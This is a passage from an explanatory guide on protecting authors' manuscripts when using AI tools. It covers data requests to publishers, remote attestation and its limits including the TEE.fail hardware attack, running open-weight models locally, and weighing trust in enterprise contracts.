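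A request to the publisher may be more useful than one to the AI company. When an editor uses an enterprise account, OpenAI handles the text on the publisher's behalf and will direct requests back to the publisher. A novelist in Europe can therefore ask the publisher which companies have received her personal data, even if her contract has no AI clause. If an editor uploaded a manuscript with her name and biography, a truthful answer should include the AI provider.

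### Remote attestation

Contracts, audits and regulators all rely on people to report accurately what happens inside the company. Remote attestation replaces part of that reliance with a check that the user's device runs before sending the text.

It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose memory the rest of the computer, including its administrator, is not supposed to be able to read. It also relies on hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different one. When the server starts, the chip calculates a running hash of everything it loads:

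m_new = H(m_old, component)

Here H is the hash function, m_old is the result so far, and the component might be the operating system or the program that runs the language model. The final m is a fingerprint of all the software, in the order it loaded. If someone adds a program that saves users' chapters to disk, the fingerprint changes.

The exchange then goes roughly as follows:

1. The company publishes its server software, or at least a fingerprint of it, in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
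2. The writer's device contacts the server and asks for proof, usually including a fresh random number so that the server can't replay an old answer.
3. The chip signs its fingerprint, together with an encryption key created inside the sealed area. It signs with a secret that the manufacturer built into it.
4. The device checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and looks for the fingerprint in the public log. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
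5. The device encrypts the chapter so that only the sealed area can open it. The model answers, and the reply comes back encrypted.

Apple brought a version of this to a mass market with Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024. Apple devices handle simple AI tasks themselves and send harder ones to Apple's servers, which use the text only to answer the request and keep nothing afterwards. Apple left out the remote login tools that its engineers would normally use to repair a server, because those tools would let them read users' text. An iPhone or Mac won't send a request to a server whose software isn't in the public log. Apple publishes the software images so that outside researchers can inspect them, and it has offered up to $1 million to anyone who finds the most serious kind of flaw.

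Private Cloud Compute protects only the requests that go to it. When Apple added ChatGPT to its Writing Tools in late 2024, text that users chose to send to ChatGPT went to OpenAI's servers instead.

Confer, a chatbot that anyone can sign up for, applies the idea to ordinary conversations. Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded the encrypted messaging app Signal, launched it at the end of 2025. It runs open-weight models inside trusted execution environments, and the user's device checks the attestation. It also encrypts saved chats with a key that stays with the user. At launch, free accounts allowed 20 messages a day and a paid subscription cost $35 a month. A novelist can use Confer without understanding the mathematics, but then relies on specialists to have examined the published code.

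### What attestation cannot show

Attestation shows which program a server runs, but not whether that program protects manuscripts. If the published program mistakenly writes chapters to a log, its fingerprint will still match. The protection therefore depends on the company publishing enough of its code and on someone competent having read it. A green tick in an app confirms only that the server runs the listed program, so an author still has to ask who has checked it.

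Attestation also covers only the sealed server. The app on the writer's laptop can copy a chapter before encrypting it. A chatbot that runs in a browser normally downloads its page again on each visit, so a dishonest company could in principle send one user an altered page. A fiction app could send its requests to an attested model while separately storing the whole manuscript in an ordinary database. Even with encryption, an eavesdropper on the network can see when a writer uses the service and roughly how much text passes.

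The hardware can also be attacked. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected memory of recent Intel and AMD server processors. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, attached between the processor and the memory chips, they extracted secret keys and could forge attestations, which would let an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The attack also undermined protections on Nvidia's AI chips, which depend on the processor beside them. Chip makers generally say their designs aren't meant to protect against attacks by someone with physical access to the machine.

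That exclusion matters more here than it would elsewhere because it weakens attestation's strongest claim, that users don't have to trust the operator. A company that owns the building can attach a device to a server's memory. Attestation still helps against break-ins of the kind that exposed KomikoAI and Vyro AI, since a remote hacker can't attach such a device. The operator or its staff would also have to tamper with hardware deliberately, which is a much bigger step than changing a setting and harder to excuse later.

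Apple tries to prevent attackers from using such tampering to target a particular person. It inspects its servers before use. It also hides who is sending each request, so an attacker who had altered one machine couldn't direct a chosen novelist's chapters to it.

### Running a model at home

A writer who runs an open-weight model on a laptop doesn't have to trust any of the four promises, because no provider receives the text. The writer can even check the promise about training, since the model is a file on the disk whose hash will be the same before and after a year of editing.

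Running a model on your own computer means accepting lower quality, largely because memory limits the model's size. Developers reduce the space each weight takes up by rounding it to about four bits, or half a byte. A model with 30 billion weights then needs around 15 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion weights and need about 500 gigabytes, which is beyond almost any home machine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their strongest models for download.

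Long texts need memory of their own, because the program stores intermediate results for every token it has read. For the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the standard calculation is

2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers = 65,536 numbers per token

At two bytes per stored value, the thriller's 120,000 tokens take up nearly 16 gigabytes, about four times the size of the model's compressed weights. A single 4,000-word chapter takes up less than one gigabyte.

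A small local model suits work on one scene or chapter at a time, such as tightening a paragraph, catching repeated words or writing a summary. It is less suited to structural questions. Judging whether a clue in chapter three prepares the reader for chapter twenty-eight, for example, requires reasoning about both chapters and everything between them, which is what small models do worst. A writer could summarise each chapter locally and then ask about the summaries, but summaries tend to drop subtle clues.

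A manuscript can still leave the laptop. If it is in a folder that syncs to OneDrive or iCloud, a copy is on someone else's server. The chat program may save conversations as files, which the nightly backup then uploads. Some programs list hosted models in the same menu as local ones, so a wrong click sends the chapter to the company hosting the model. A web search feature may also put a phrase from the draft into a query. Malware, or a thief who has the unlocked laptop, can read everything on it.

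The simplest way to check whether a model runs locally is to turn off the internet connection and see if it still answers a question. Writers can check few other guarantees in this field so easily. The program could still send a record when the connection returns, so someone with a very sensitive draft can block it in the computer's firewall or keep the machine offline until the work is finished.

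### Relying on contracts and reputation

The first argument for trusting an enterprise contract is that the company has little to gain by breaking it and much to lose. One unpublished thriller is worth almost nothing to a company that trains on trillions of words, and its customers include banks, hospitals and law firms that would leave if it were caught lying about their data. Breaking the promise on a large scale would involve many employees, any of whom could talk, and a lawsuit can force the company to open its records, as the New York Times case did. Publishers already trust email and cloud storage companies with the same manuscripts for much the same reasons. A writer who uses a less capable model to avoid the risk also gets worse help every day, while the breach may never happen.

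The argument from reputation is fairly strong, particularly for novels. But concern for its reputation restrains a company only if customers find out what it did, and an author whose draft entered a training set would probably never know. OkCupid went about twelve years without admitting what had happened to its users' photos. The large AI companies have more to lose than OkCupid did, but the makers of small writing apps have less, and some may have no established reputation.

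A company's motive to misuse a draft also depends on what the draft contains. A proof of a famous problem or a promising family of enzymes could be worth a great deal to an AI company that wants to announce its own discoveries. The Navier–Stokes dispute showed how hard it is to get a full answer from a company about training, even when the whole field is watching. Researchers with the most valuable ideas therefore have the least reason to rely on goodwill and would benefit most from using attested servers or their own machines. Universities could make it much easier to protect drafts by running a large open-weight model on their own hardware. Its output would be better than that of a model on a laptop, and researchers would rely on the promises of an institution they can question in person instead of those of an outside company.
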